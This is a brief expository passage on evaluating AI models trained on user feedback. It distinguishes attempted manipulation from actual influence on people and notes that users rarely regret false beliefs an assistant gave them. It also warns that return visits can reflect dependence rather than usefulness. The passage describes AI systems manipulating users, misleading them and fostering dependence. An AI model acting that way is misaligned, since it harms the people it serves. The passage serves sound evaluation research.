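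An evaluation of a model trained on user feedback should measure the model's manipulative behaviour separately from its influence on people, because a model may attempt manipulation without success, or influence people through answers that no judge would flag. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures the two separately in experiments on public policy, finance and health with participants in the United States, Britain and India.

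Claude's users rarely regretted false beliefs, so a delayed rating isn't enough to catch that kind of harm, and the developer has to check the beliefs against the facts. Return visits are also a poor substitute, because people come back to assistants they have become dependent on as well as to useful ones. OpenAI nevertheless watches return visits as a sign of usefulness, and Meta chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention. The follow-up should report response rates for each subgroup, since the people an assistant has harmed may be the least likely to answer.
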